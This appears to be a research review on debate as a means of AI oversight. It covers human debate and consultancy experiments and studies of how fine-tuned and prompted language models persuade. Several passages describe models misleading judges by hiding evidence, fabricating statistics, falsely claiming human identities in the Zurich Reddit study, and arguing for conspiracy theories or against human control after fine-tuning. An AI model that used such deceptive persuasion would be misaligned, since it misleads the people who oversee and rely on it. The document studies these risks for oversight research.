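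Judges also favored longer arguments. Every ten extra words raised the chance that a judge picked an answer by about 1.2 percentage points. Yet arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so judges could infer little or nothing about the truth from it. The effect is small, and the content of longer arguments may have persuaded judges, rather than the length itself. Still, this is one of the few cases where researchers measured both how much a feature persuades and how often it goes with true answers. They found no such pattern in vocabulary. The most common words, which included "ship" and "planet", were much the same in arguments that convinced all three judges as in those that convinced none.

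Nearly a quarter of the 91 judges who completed a survey said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them. These judges were no more accurate than the others. A judge who ignores every argument avoids being misled by false ones but also learns nothing from true ones.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the arguments had failed because nobody answered them. It added a round of counter-arguments, again with larger bonuses for defending a wrong answer. The 16 best judges from a pilot had up to five minutes per judgment. With only a weak incentive to abstain when unsure, judges who saw the counter-arguments gave a wrong answer 20.7% of the time, compared with 17.5% for judges who saw neither arguments nor counter-arguments. They were also more often confidently wrong. These differences were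 not statistically significant, and they disappeared when the pay made it worthwhile to abstain unless at least 75% sure.

One exchange shows how a writer could defend a wrong answer with genuine quotations and a plausible inference. The question was about an alien ship's main concern, which was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. In the wrong answer, the masters were bounty hunters, though the story never mentions any. The writer defending this answer quoted the ship's worry about damaged passengers and argued that bounty hunters typically want captives unharmed. The writer of the counter-argument then called the honest argument "deceptive" for leaving out the masters' ill intent.

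In a sample of the arguments, the researchers found that writers with a clearly right answer tended to point to facts in the text, while writers with a clearly wrong one used more varied methods, including taking facts out of context and lying. The arguments for wrong answers were still competent. The researchers rated how close each argument came to the best available case, and those for wrong answers averaged 7.2 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for right ones.

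### When debate beat consultancy

The next experiment from the same university had a better result. Michael and colleagues collected 154 debates and 96 consultancies from 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on the university's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and remained so after the researchers allowed for differences between judges. They also developed the consultancy condition several months into the project, when the mix of participants had changed.

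Human consultants who were assigned the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. Consultants also quoted more new text per round than debaters did, about 400 characters compared with 360, so quoting more evidence did not guarantee that they selected it fairly.

Michael and colleagues published a pair of transcripts, chosen as an illustration, in which the same false answer won in consultancy and lost in debate. The judge had to decide why a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans in a story. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the false one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The consultant kept citing a real line from Pashkov, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." When the judge asked what evidence an opponent would use, the consultant mentioned that the Cubans were later arrested but called the other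 answer a tough sell. The consultant never revealed that Pashkov had planted their invoice in a stolen car. After eleven speeches, the judge suspected something was missing but still gave the false answer 60%.

In the debate, the false side quoted the same line, and after one round the judge was 70% confident in the false answer. The honest debater then quoted the passage about the planted invoice, which gave the judge the evidence needed to interpret that line, and the judge finished 99% confident in the correct answer.

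The researchers reviewed every wrong verdict by hand and labeled its causes, often more than one. Each format had only about 25 wrong verdicts, so the percentages are rough.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | n/a |
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
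| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |

Rhetoric and style account for about two mistakes in each format. Missing evidence and appeals to what the judge already found plausible caused far more. The researchers may have undercounted mistakes caused by style, since a judge may not notice being swayed by a smooth manner and a transcript may not show it. But if the table is even roughly right, a model that copied these speakers would mislead judges more by leaving out evidence than by its style.

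Judges' confidence was still unreliable in debates. When judges ended a debate at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, they tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies.

### Why the results differ

The studies tested different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who can already skim the story, while Michael and colleagues tested whether an opponent helps someone who sees only what the speakers choose to quote. Judges in the second study started close to 50% accuracy, so arguments had more room to help or mislead them. An opponent can be very useful to such judges even if arguments don't help a reader who has the text.

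Debate length probably matters too. Writers in the two earlier studies never had to defend their claims beyond a fixed point. In the later debates, which averaged 2.7 rounds, the judge could always ask for another round, so a lie might later count against the speaker. The judge in the Pashkov debate would have chosen the wrong answer after the first round, as several others did. Judges could also ask questions, which gave the honest side a chance to spot the kind of misunderstanding that ruined Irving and Askell's debate. The experiments changed length and interaction together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

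Verified quotations may explain why reading debates went better than physics debates, but not why the reading studies differed, since all three used real text from the story. A judge can confirm from a quotation that Pashkov planted an invoice, but has no passage to check for what a physics debater meant by "the iceberg". Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, perhaps because their debaters could settle most questions with a few quotations. On average, a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

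The effect of skill is harder to predict, because practised debaters find better evidence for the truth but also build better cases for falsehoods. The judges in the last study had an unusual advantage, since they came from the same group as the debaters and attended sessions about what had gone wrong. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that their debaters may have missed a stronger dishonest strategy. Irving and Askell emphasise winning strategies because of this worry.

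### What a model could learn from these transcripts

Half of the speeches in the reading experiments defend a false answer by design. Training on them wouldn't necessarily teach a model that false answers are true, because the model's input includes the assigned answer. The model would learn how a person argues for an assigned answer. Debate needs a debater who argues for the wrong answer so that the honest debater has something to refute.

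What a model could learn from human debaters depends on the format. In the one-turn arguments, people fit genuine quotations to almost any answer, and no one challenges the fit. The two-turn arguments add replies, some of which make false accusations of deception. In the early physics debates, people dodge questions and change the meaning of their words. Arnesen and colleagues later took their human speeches from the debates of Michael and colleagues, which contain more direct answers to objections and to the judge.

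The false side lost 84% of the debates collected by Michael and colleagues, so if a model imitated every speech, most of the attempts to mislead that it copied would be failed ones. If developers kept only the winning side of each debate, the share defending a false answer would fall from 50% to 16%, but all of those false-side debaters would have fooled a judge. The same filter would leave a larger false share in consultancy. Dishonest consultants succeeded 40% of the time, and the overall accuracy of 74% implies that honest ones succeeded about 88% of the time, so about 31% of successful consultancies would defend a false answer (0.40 divided by 1.28).

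Honest debaters also said something false and got caught in about two of the wrongly judged debates, and at least one lied deliberately because they thought it would help. The feedback sessions produced advice for dishonest consultants. If the judge asks for evidence on the other side, they can say that the text contains none, though looking cooperative can also help. A model that imitated consultants who followed this advice would learn to seem helpful while hiding the passage the judge needs.

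## Does training on human arguments pass on their persuasive moves?

Imitation training pushes a model to use a persuasive move about as often as people used it in similar situations. The pressure comes from the quantity that training reduces, called the cross-entropy loss. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, give it in this form:

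$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example text, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to each word, given the prompt and the words before it. The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the word the person wrote.

To see what this does to a persuasive move, suppose people open with a confident assertion in a share $p$ of their speeches, and the model does so in a share $q$. If we ignore everything else about the speeches, the average loss is

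$$-p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. If people use the move 20% of the time, the loss is 0.500 for a model that also uses it 20% of the time, 0.545 for one that uses it 10% of the time, and 0.592 for one that uses it 40% of the time. Training therefore penalises the model for using the move too rarely as well as too often.

The match also depends on context. If people dodge questions mainly when they are defending a false answer, a model that can distinguish its true answers from its false ones should learn to dodge mainly when its answer is false. A model that can't will behave differently, and possibly worse. In an invented example, human debaters sound confident in 60% of speeches for true answers and 40% of speeches for false ones. Confidence then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a judge who starts at even odds should be 60% sure an answer is true after hearing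 a confident speech for it. A model that can't distinguish true answers from false ones can at best copy the overall rate, sounding confident in 50% of speeches on both sides. It then sounds confident as often as people do, but its confidence is no longer evidence of truth. The likelihood ratio falls to 1, and a judge who still moves to 60% is misled.

Real models match these rates only roughly. Small training sets give poor estimates of how often rare moves occur, and developers often set a model to favour its most probable words, which makes common moves even more common.

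### Keeping only the winning arguments

Developers often train on arguments that succeeded, and moves that help an argument win are more common in those than in arguments overall. Suppose a move appears in 20% of arguments, and that arguments win 60% of the time with it and 45% without it. Out of 100 arguments, 20 contain the move and 12 of those win. Of the other 80, 36 win. The move therefore appears in 12 of the 48 winning arguments, or 25%, and a model that imitates them will use it about that often.

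Keeping only the winning arguments multiplies the odds that an argument uses the move by the ratio of the win rate with the move to the win rate without it, here 60/45, or 4/3. One round has a modest effect, but a developer could train a model on the winners, have it write new arguments, keep the winners among those and train again. If the win rates stayed the same, the share of arguments using the move would rise from 20% to 25%, 31% and 37% over the first three rounds, and would pass half in the fifth.

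This calculation would give the same answer for a decisive quotation and for an invented statistic.

### Imitative falsehoods

The best-known evidence that models learn human errors by imitation concerns false beliefs. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition, such as what happens if you break a mirror. They called a model's false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the model gives it because such answers are likely in its training text. Their best version of GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones, as we might expect if they had learned human text more closely. But the researchers chose many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so the test made the problem look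 more common than it was.

The link between size and falsehood did not last, as later and larger models did better on TruthfulQA. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 suggests why. After pretraining alone, GPT-4 was only slightly more truthful than GPT-3.5, and most of its advantage appeared after training on human feedback. Scores on the original test also mean less than they used to. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could get nearly 80% on its multiple-choice version without using the questions. TruthfulQA is still good evidence about what pretraining passes on, but it doesn't reliably show how a finished model behaves.

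Persuasive moves may be harder to train away than false beliefs. A rater who knows that broken mirrors don't bring bad luck can mark that claim as wrong, but may well prefer an argument with a confident tone or a well-chosen quotation, since neither is wrong in itself.

### Do fine-tuned models copy the moves?

Most experiments test only one of three things: whether a model uses the same persuasive moves as people, whether it persuades more people, or whether it misleads them. These can occur separately, since a model could use the moves without persuading anyone or persuade more people without misleading them. Copying is the easiest to check because researchers can count features in the text.

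Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, fine-tuned several models on human tweets and compared their output with 11,000 other human tweets. They scored each feature from −1 to +1. For emojis, +1 would mean that every AI tweet had more than every human tweet, and 0 would mean no tendency either way. Before fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.92 for emojis, 0.60 for length and 0.39 for contractions. After fine-tuning on at most 2,000 tweets, it scored 0.05, 0.08 and −0.02. The researchers also asked 250 people to tell human tweets from tweets by the original or fine-tuned model, and they were right only 54% of the time about the fine-tuned one.

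Hashtags were an exception. GPT-4o used too many before fine-tuning (0.26) and too few afterwards (−0.29). The training tweets were on random topics, while the comparison tweets were about controversies such as Brexit and #MeToo, where people probably use more hashtags. If that is the reason, the model applied the hashtag rate it learned in training to topics where people use more. A debater trained on arguments about short stories might likewise carry habits from those arguments into debates about physics.

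Other evidence suggests that models drift from human style when developers train them for something besides imitation. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier comparison in which Llama models with only pretraining emulated human text better than versions tuned to follow instructions. The tuned models overused certain constructions, such as nouns made from verbs, which they used 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did.

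*Incivility and Rigidity* (Churina and Jaidka, 2024) reports the closest test of whether models copy argumentative moves. Churina and Jaidka fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, only on posts written by people. They trained one version on political posts from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum and another on Twitter replies to members of the US Congress. The models then wrote arguments from keywords in posts they had not seen. Churina and Jaidka scored each text from 0 to 12 for how strongly it opposed another person's view and how far it agreed with or acknowledged that view. An AI model did most of the scoring, and its scores agreed closely with those of human annotators.

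| Average score (0–12) | Human posts | Fine-tuned model | Unmodified model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opposition, Reddit | 7.86 | 7.72 | 0.92 |
| Opposition, Twitter | 8.06 | 8.22 | 1.76 |
| Agreement, Reddit | 2.08 | 1.62 | 1.36 |
| Agreement, Twitter | 0.62 | 0.74 | 2.12 |

The unmodified GPT-3.5 almost never disagreed, but fine-tuning on only about 1,400 Reddit posts or 2,900 tweets brought its level of opposition almost exactly to the human level on both platforms. Its pretraining data presumably included many angry arguments, and later training had made its output polite. If so, a small set of human posts was enough to restore the earlier behavior. The pipeline of Arnesen and colleagues uses even fewer examples, 564 human speeches, but these are longer than tweets, so they could plausibly have a similar effect.

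The match was less close on other measures. An automatic tool that rates online comments gave the human tweets a curiosity score of 0.32 and the model fine-tuned on tweets 0.51. The unmodified model, given a few example tweets in its prompt, scored 0.91, so fine-tuning closed only about two thirds of the gap.

These results support the rate-matching account, but opposition is an ordinary part of debate and isn't misleading in itself. Nobody has run the same test on quoting out of context, evasion or changing a word's meaning midway, the moves that caused trouble in the human debates. Those moves depend on how a sentence relates to the evidence, so they are harder to count than emojis and may also be harder for a model to learn.

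Bad reasoning would be a better test than disagreement, and *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (Mouchel, Paul and colleagues, 2024) comes close to testing whether models inherit it. The team fine-tuned two small models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on 1,968 arguments of 5 to 20 words each. GPT-4 then found fallacies, mostly faulty generalisations, in 34.5% and 32.5% of the models' new arguments. But the team assumed that the training arguments contained no fallacies and never checked. The models may have reproduced a similar rate of fallacies in the training data, or introduced fallacies that weren't there. Either could be true, because it is hard to support a general claim in fifteen words without overgeneralising.

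### Do they persuade more people?

The clearest case of a model trained only on winning human arguments comes from a University of Zurich experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView without telling its users. Moderators, users and Reddit objected when they found out, and the team decided not to publish its results, as The Decoder reported. An extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), still gives the main figures.

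The team randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B replied based on the text of the post. In the second, the same models also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, politics and other characteristics. In the third, GPT-4o replied after being fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas for changing a poster's mind. In every condition, the models wrote 16 candidate replies and an AI judge picked one in a knockout tournament. The team excluded posts that users had deleted and analysed the remaining 478.

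The model fine-tuned on successful human arguments earned a delta for 9.0% of its comments, compared with 2.7% for human comments. The prompted models, which had no such training, earned deltas about twice as often as the fine-tuned model, at 16.8% without personal details and 18.0% with them.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the prompted conditions mixed three models and the fine-tuned one used only GPT-4o. With so few posts, the plausible ranges for the two rates also overlap slightly (5% to 14% and 12% to 23%). Still, if imitating winning human comments were a powerful way to learn persuasion, the fine-tuned model should have been more persuasive than the prompted ones. The rate-matching account may explain why it wasn't. Winning comments contain only somewhat more of whatever persuades people, so a model that imitates them becomes more like a typical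 commenter on the forum, and typical commenters rarely change anyone's mind.

Two other experiments found that fine-tuning did have an effect, but both used a dataset in which most of the arguments came from AI. Anthropic released it in 2024 with a study by Esin Durmus and colleagues, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. The team wrote 56 claims, one on each side of 28 topics on which few people have fixed opinions, such as rules for space exploration. Three people wrote arguments of about 250 words for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Versions of Anthropic's Claude wrote arguments for the same claims under four prompts. The first asked for a compelling case, the second for the work of an expert persuasive writer and the third for logical reasoning, while the fourth allowed Claude to make up facts, statistics and sources. Readers rated their support for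 the claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. The dataset contains 3,939 such samples, according to *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026).

With three writers for each of 56 claims, the dataset has about 168 human arguments, roughly 13% of its 1,294. Another 280, or 22%, came from the prompt that allowed fabrication. A model trained on the whole dataset therefore gets more arguments from that prompt than from people.

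Dalmiere and colleagues used this dataset in the best available test of whether such training makes a model more persuasive. They began with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in a version altered to refuse fewer requests, and trained it in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on text from websites that promote conspiracy theories.
2. They fine-tuned the result on claims and arguments from the Anthropic dataset.
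3. They applied a preference method called identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO, using pairs of arguments from the same dataset that had moved readers by very different amounts.

The researchers kept a copy of the model after each stage. Each of 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny. The texts came from one of the three copies, from GPT-4, or from a neutral set used for comparison. All the AI texts were tailored to the participant's background and values. Participants stated their position before and after each text, and the researchers averaged how far the positions moved.

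| Source of the texts | Average attitude change |
|---|---:|
| Neutral texts | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Model after conspiracy texts | 0.103 |
| Model after persuasion dataset | 0.178 |
| Model after preference optimisation | 0.185 |

Fine-tuning on the persuasion dataset raised attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy stage. This means that a random reader of the later model's texts would change their attitude more than a random reader of the earlier model's texts about 58% of the time. The gain was largest among people who had disagreed with the statements at the start (0.146) and close to zero among those who had largely agreed (0.019), perhaps because they had little room to agree more.

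The conspiracy stage makes this result hard to interpret. Dalmiere and colleagues included it because the altered Llama still refused instructions to be more persuasive, and training on conspiracy texts overcame the refusals. As a result, they never tested an ordinary model. The next stage may have helped partly by switching the model from writing conspiracy web pages to writing short arguments about a given claim, which would make any writer's texts more convincing. The instructions also differed between the two stages. In one, they asked the model for its honest opinion of a text, and in the other, for a more persuasive version of it.

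The experiment also doesn't show that human tricks caused the gain. Conspiracy websites are full of human persuasion, so the model had already imitated much of it before it saw an argument by Claude. The larger gain came from a dataset that people had mostly not written. The researchers don't describe removing the 280 arguments with permission to fabricate, so invented evidence may also have contributed. Counting the persuasive moves in the models' texts would have helped to settle this, but the researchers didn't do so.

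Preference optimisation added almost nothing, with an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. Dalmiere and colleagues point out that failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The preference pairs came from the dataset the model had just learned from, so there may have been little left to learn. The pairs were also noisy, because each argument was rated by a single reader and could be preferred just because that reader was easy to persuade. The learning rate, which sets how far the model changes at each step, was a small fraction of the rates they had tried in fine-tuning. A stronger reward signal could give a very different result.

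GPT-4 moved people no further than the neutral texts did, even though it received a persuasive prompt and each participant's details. This is puzzling because other studies have found similar models quite persuasive. Something about the texts or the setting may have made GPT-4 less persuasive here, so the other figures may not hold in other settings.

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) used the same dataset to test whether a model trained to persuade on harmless topics would start persuading on other topics without being asked. They removed the 280 arguments written with permission to fabricate, which left 1,014, about 17% of them by people. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, to answer each claim with an argument for it.

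The test used 600 new claims. For each, a simulated user said they doubted or rejected the claim, and an AI evaluator decided whether the model's reply tried to persuade them to accept it. The model had no instructions to persuade anyone.

| Type of claim | Attempts before | Attempts after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Undermining human control | 25% | 33% |
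| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial opinions | 78% | 77% |

The original model usually gave a balanced answer. For example, when a user saw little difference between fresh and bottled juice, it called this a thoughtful perspective and mentioned the merits of both. The fine-tuned model called the taste of fresh juice "simply unparalleled".

The simplest explanation is that the model learned a format. Every training example put a claim in the prompt and a one-sided argument for it in the reply, and the model did the same when the claim was a conspiracy theory. This is a real risk, but a dataset written entirely by AI could teach the same format, so it has little to do with human tricks. Chang and colleagues describe their remaining arguments as factual, but removing the prompt that allowed fabrication doesn't guarantee that the rest are true. They tested one small model on one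 dataset and counted attempts to persuade without measuring whether anyone's beliefs changed.

### Do they mislead judges more?

None of these experiments measured judge accuracy, and a rise in persuasiveness doesn't tell us which way accuracy will go. Imagine a consultant whose assigned answer is right half the time. A judge accepts the answer in 70% of cases where it is right and 50% of cases where it is wrong, so the judge's accuracy is 60%. After training, the consultant's overall success rises by ten percentage points. That could happen in several ways:

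| Judge accepts right answers | Judge accepts wrong answers | Judge accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 85% | 55% | 65% |
| 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 65% | 55% |

The consultant has become equally persuasive in every row, but the judge's accuracy may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Telling these cases apart requires questions with known answers, but Dalmiere and colleagues asked about matters of opinion, such as whether public officials should earn the minimum wage.

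Chang and colleagues' figures give a partial answer, because some of the claims they tested are known to be true or false. Before fine-tuning, the model argued for 91% of harmless factual claims and 23% of conspiracy theories. If we count the factual claims as true and the conspiracy theories as false, it was about four times as likely to argue for a true claim as for a false one. After fine-tuning, it argued for 59% of conspiracy theories, so even if it argued for every factual claim, it could be at most 1.7 times as likely to argue for a true one. Someone who kept trusting the model's support as much as before would therefore be misled more often. This doesn't apply to a debater, which argues for whichever answer it is assigned. Its support for an answer is already no evidence that the answer is true, so a sensible judge ignores that support.

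The Zurich comments contain a clearer example of a move that is usually truthful when people use it but not when a model does. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, had an AI model code the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed moderators to release. In 43% of them, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own, such as a profession. People on the forum who say they work in a hospital usually do, which is some reason to listen to them about hospitals, but the same claim from a model is always false. A model that makes such claims at the human rate would therefore mislead readers more than the people it learned them from.

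We can't attribute those comments to fine-tuning, however, because the released archive doesn't show which condition each comment came from, and the fine-tuned model wrote only some of them. Across all the accounts, three quarters of the comments cited an outside source such as a law or a study, while most human counter-arguments on the forum appeal to no authority, according to earlier research that Jaidka and Ahmed cite. So the prompted models, the tournament or both probably had a large influence on the style.

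Of the four prompts Anthropic used, the one that allowed Claude to make things up produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Training only on the most persuasive arguments in the dataset would therefore tend to increase the share of fabricated evidence. People hardly changed their minds when Claude argued against indisputable facts such as the freezing point of water, but judges of oversight models rarely deal with questions that are so clearly settled.

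### The missing comparison

No known study trains the same model on human arguments and on a matched alternative, then measures the effect on its judges. The 2024 debate pipeline mixed human and GPT-4 speeches without testing them separately. Larger studies of political persuasion also trained models to persuade, but on questions of opinion.

Researchers could run a first version with existing data. They would fine-tune one copy of a model on the 564 human speeches and another on 564 of the GPT-4-Turbo speeches, matched for length, question difficulty and the share defending a false answer. A third copy would get no debate speeches. Each copy would then argue for both right and wrong answers to new questions, with the same instructions. The researchers would compare each move's likelihood ratio with how far it shifted judges' beliefs, and record judge accuracy. If human speeches pass on misleading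 moves, the copy trained on them should use those moves more often than the other copies do, and its judges should be wrong more often.

The third copy matters because fine-tuning on any debates teaches the debate format, which alone could change how persuasive a model is. Varying one move at a time would also help. For example, an editor could rewrite the human speeches in a neutral tone while keeping every quotation and inference. Comparing a copy trained on the edited speeches with one trained on the originals would show how much of any harm came from tone.

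Such an experiment would need about 1,250 independent judgments for each copy to detect a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70% by the usual statistical standards, while Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates in their whole project. AI judges would make so many judgments practical, but they may have different weaknesses from people.

Even a well-run version would test only what fine-tuning adds, because every copy, like GPT-4-Turbo, would already have learned from human arguments in pretraining. If the copies misled judges equally often, the human speeches might be harmless, or pretraining might already have taught the model everything in them. To tell which, researchers would have to pretrain a model without human arguments, which would be very expensive and would remove much of the text that shows how people reason.

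## How do language models persuade compared with people?

If language models learned to persuade by copying people, they should use much the same techniques as people and succeed for much the same reasons. But similar techniques wouldn't prove that models copied them. A person and a model might both sound confident simply because confidence persuades the audience they share. Large differences are more informative, because copying alone wouldn't explain them.

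### A quiz with right answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) offers the most useful comparison for oversight because its questions had right answers. In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two options per question. 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the software randomly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not help.

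Each question was therefore a short consultancy.

| Quiz takers' accuracy | Alone | With a person | With Claude |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and lowered it more when it argued for a wrong one. Averaged across the two rows, quiz takers were right 70.2% of the time with a human persuader and 68.8% with Claude, compared with 70.2% alone. Claude was more persuasive, but it was no more useful to someone who couldn't tell whether it had been told to defend the right answer. Claude lowered accuracy more than it raised it, but this doesn't show that it was better at arguing for wrong answers, because accuracy that starts at about 70% can fall further than it can rise.

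In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, quiz takers did worse on average with the model than alone. Those working alone got 75.3% right, while those with DeepSeek averaged 70.7%, with 83.6% when it argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the team compared DeepSeek with those from the main experiment, using only the types of question common to both. Quiz takers accepted wrong answers more often from DeepSeek than from people (35% against 28%), but they were not significantly more likely to accept right ones from it.

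Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank during the quiz. On the first question, quiz takers chose Claude's assigned answer about 13 percentage points more often than a human persuader's. The gap then narrowed by about a point per question, which leaves roughly four points by the tenth. Almost all of the decline came from questions where Claude defended the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues also found that quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterward, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

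This fits Sah and colleagues' earlier finding that people think less of a confident adviser who turns out to be wrong. The effect should help a judge who sees the same model repeatedly, but only if the judge knows some of the answers independently. Listeners may also have recognised the model's style. An AI rater found many more repeated rhetorical patterns in the models' chats than in people's, and listeners may resist a tactic once they recognise it.

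To find out why Claude was more persuasive, the team counted words that express certainty. Claude used more "maximizers", such as "absolutely" and "completely", and quiz takers complied more often with persuaders who used them. In a statistical model with several features of the text, maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's overall advantage of about 8. This is weak evidence of the confidence heuristic, because the researchers didn't vary the wording at random, and DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude but persuaded fewer people. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people. Length accounted for 4.8 points in the same statistical model, but that estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero.

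### Counting the claims

Much larger experiments suggest that length matters because longer messages can include more claims. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with AI models between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments covered 707 issues and 19 models, from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group.

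The team defined information density as the number of fact-checkable claims a model made in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87). A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings also agreed closely with the professionals' (0.84). Information density counts true and false claims equally, and accuracy is a separate measure.

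Each model received one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others described techniques that researchers have studied in people, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or listening at length before arguing (deep canvassing). The most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing were less persuasive than the basic instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

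The team also tried two ways of making models more persuasive, which correspond closely to imitation and reward. For imitation, they fine-tuned two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This had no significant effect on persuasion (0.26 points) and raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points. Fine-tuning on the Anthropic dataset had made a small model more persuasive, but that model started from conspiracy texts. Every persuader in the new experiment's examples was an AI model, so the result is about imitating persuasive models rather than persuasive people.

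To build a reward model, the team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This selection raised the Llama models' persuasive effect by 2.3 points without changing the models themselves. It also added about 1.2 claims per conversation and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With the smaller Llama model, selection raised the effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an unmodified GPT-4o. It raised the effect of the leading commercial models by only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar to leave much choice.

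The loss of accuracy was larger in other comparisons. Overall, the checker rated 81% of claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The team also used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points and contained an average of 22.1 claims from the language models, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the averages were 9.4 points and 5.6 claims, with 16.0% inaccurate. The 500 conversations therefore contained six or seven inaccurate claims each, on average, compared with about one across all conditions.

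Two other factors thought to make models more persuasive had smaller effects. Giving the model personal information about the listener added 0.4 points, and training a model with ten times as much computation added about 1.6.

### Newer models against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much better human persuaders, a group of 56 elite debaters that included four world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than that. The models had instructions to use facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best in 2025.

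The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the models sent 294 words almost instantly. The team therefore ran another version that limited the models to human length and speed. The models then made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and they lost their lead. They did exactly as well as a group of the same debaters who had returned after eight hours of coaching.

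Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and it explained just as much among the human groups alone. Models and people did not differ significantly in persuasive effect after adjustment for the number of claims. Models therefore don't seem to have a persuasive technique that people lack. Competitive debaters already train to produce a lot of factual evidence quickly, but models can write it faster than anyone can type.

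The coaching result is consistent with this. After coaching, debaters made 54% more claims without becoming significantly more persuasive, but that was only 1.6 extra claims per conversation. At the 2025 rate of 0.3 points per claim, these should add about half a point, which is too little for the experiment to detect. The effect of the cap on the models is harder to interpret because it changed their length, speed and number of claims together.

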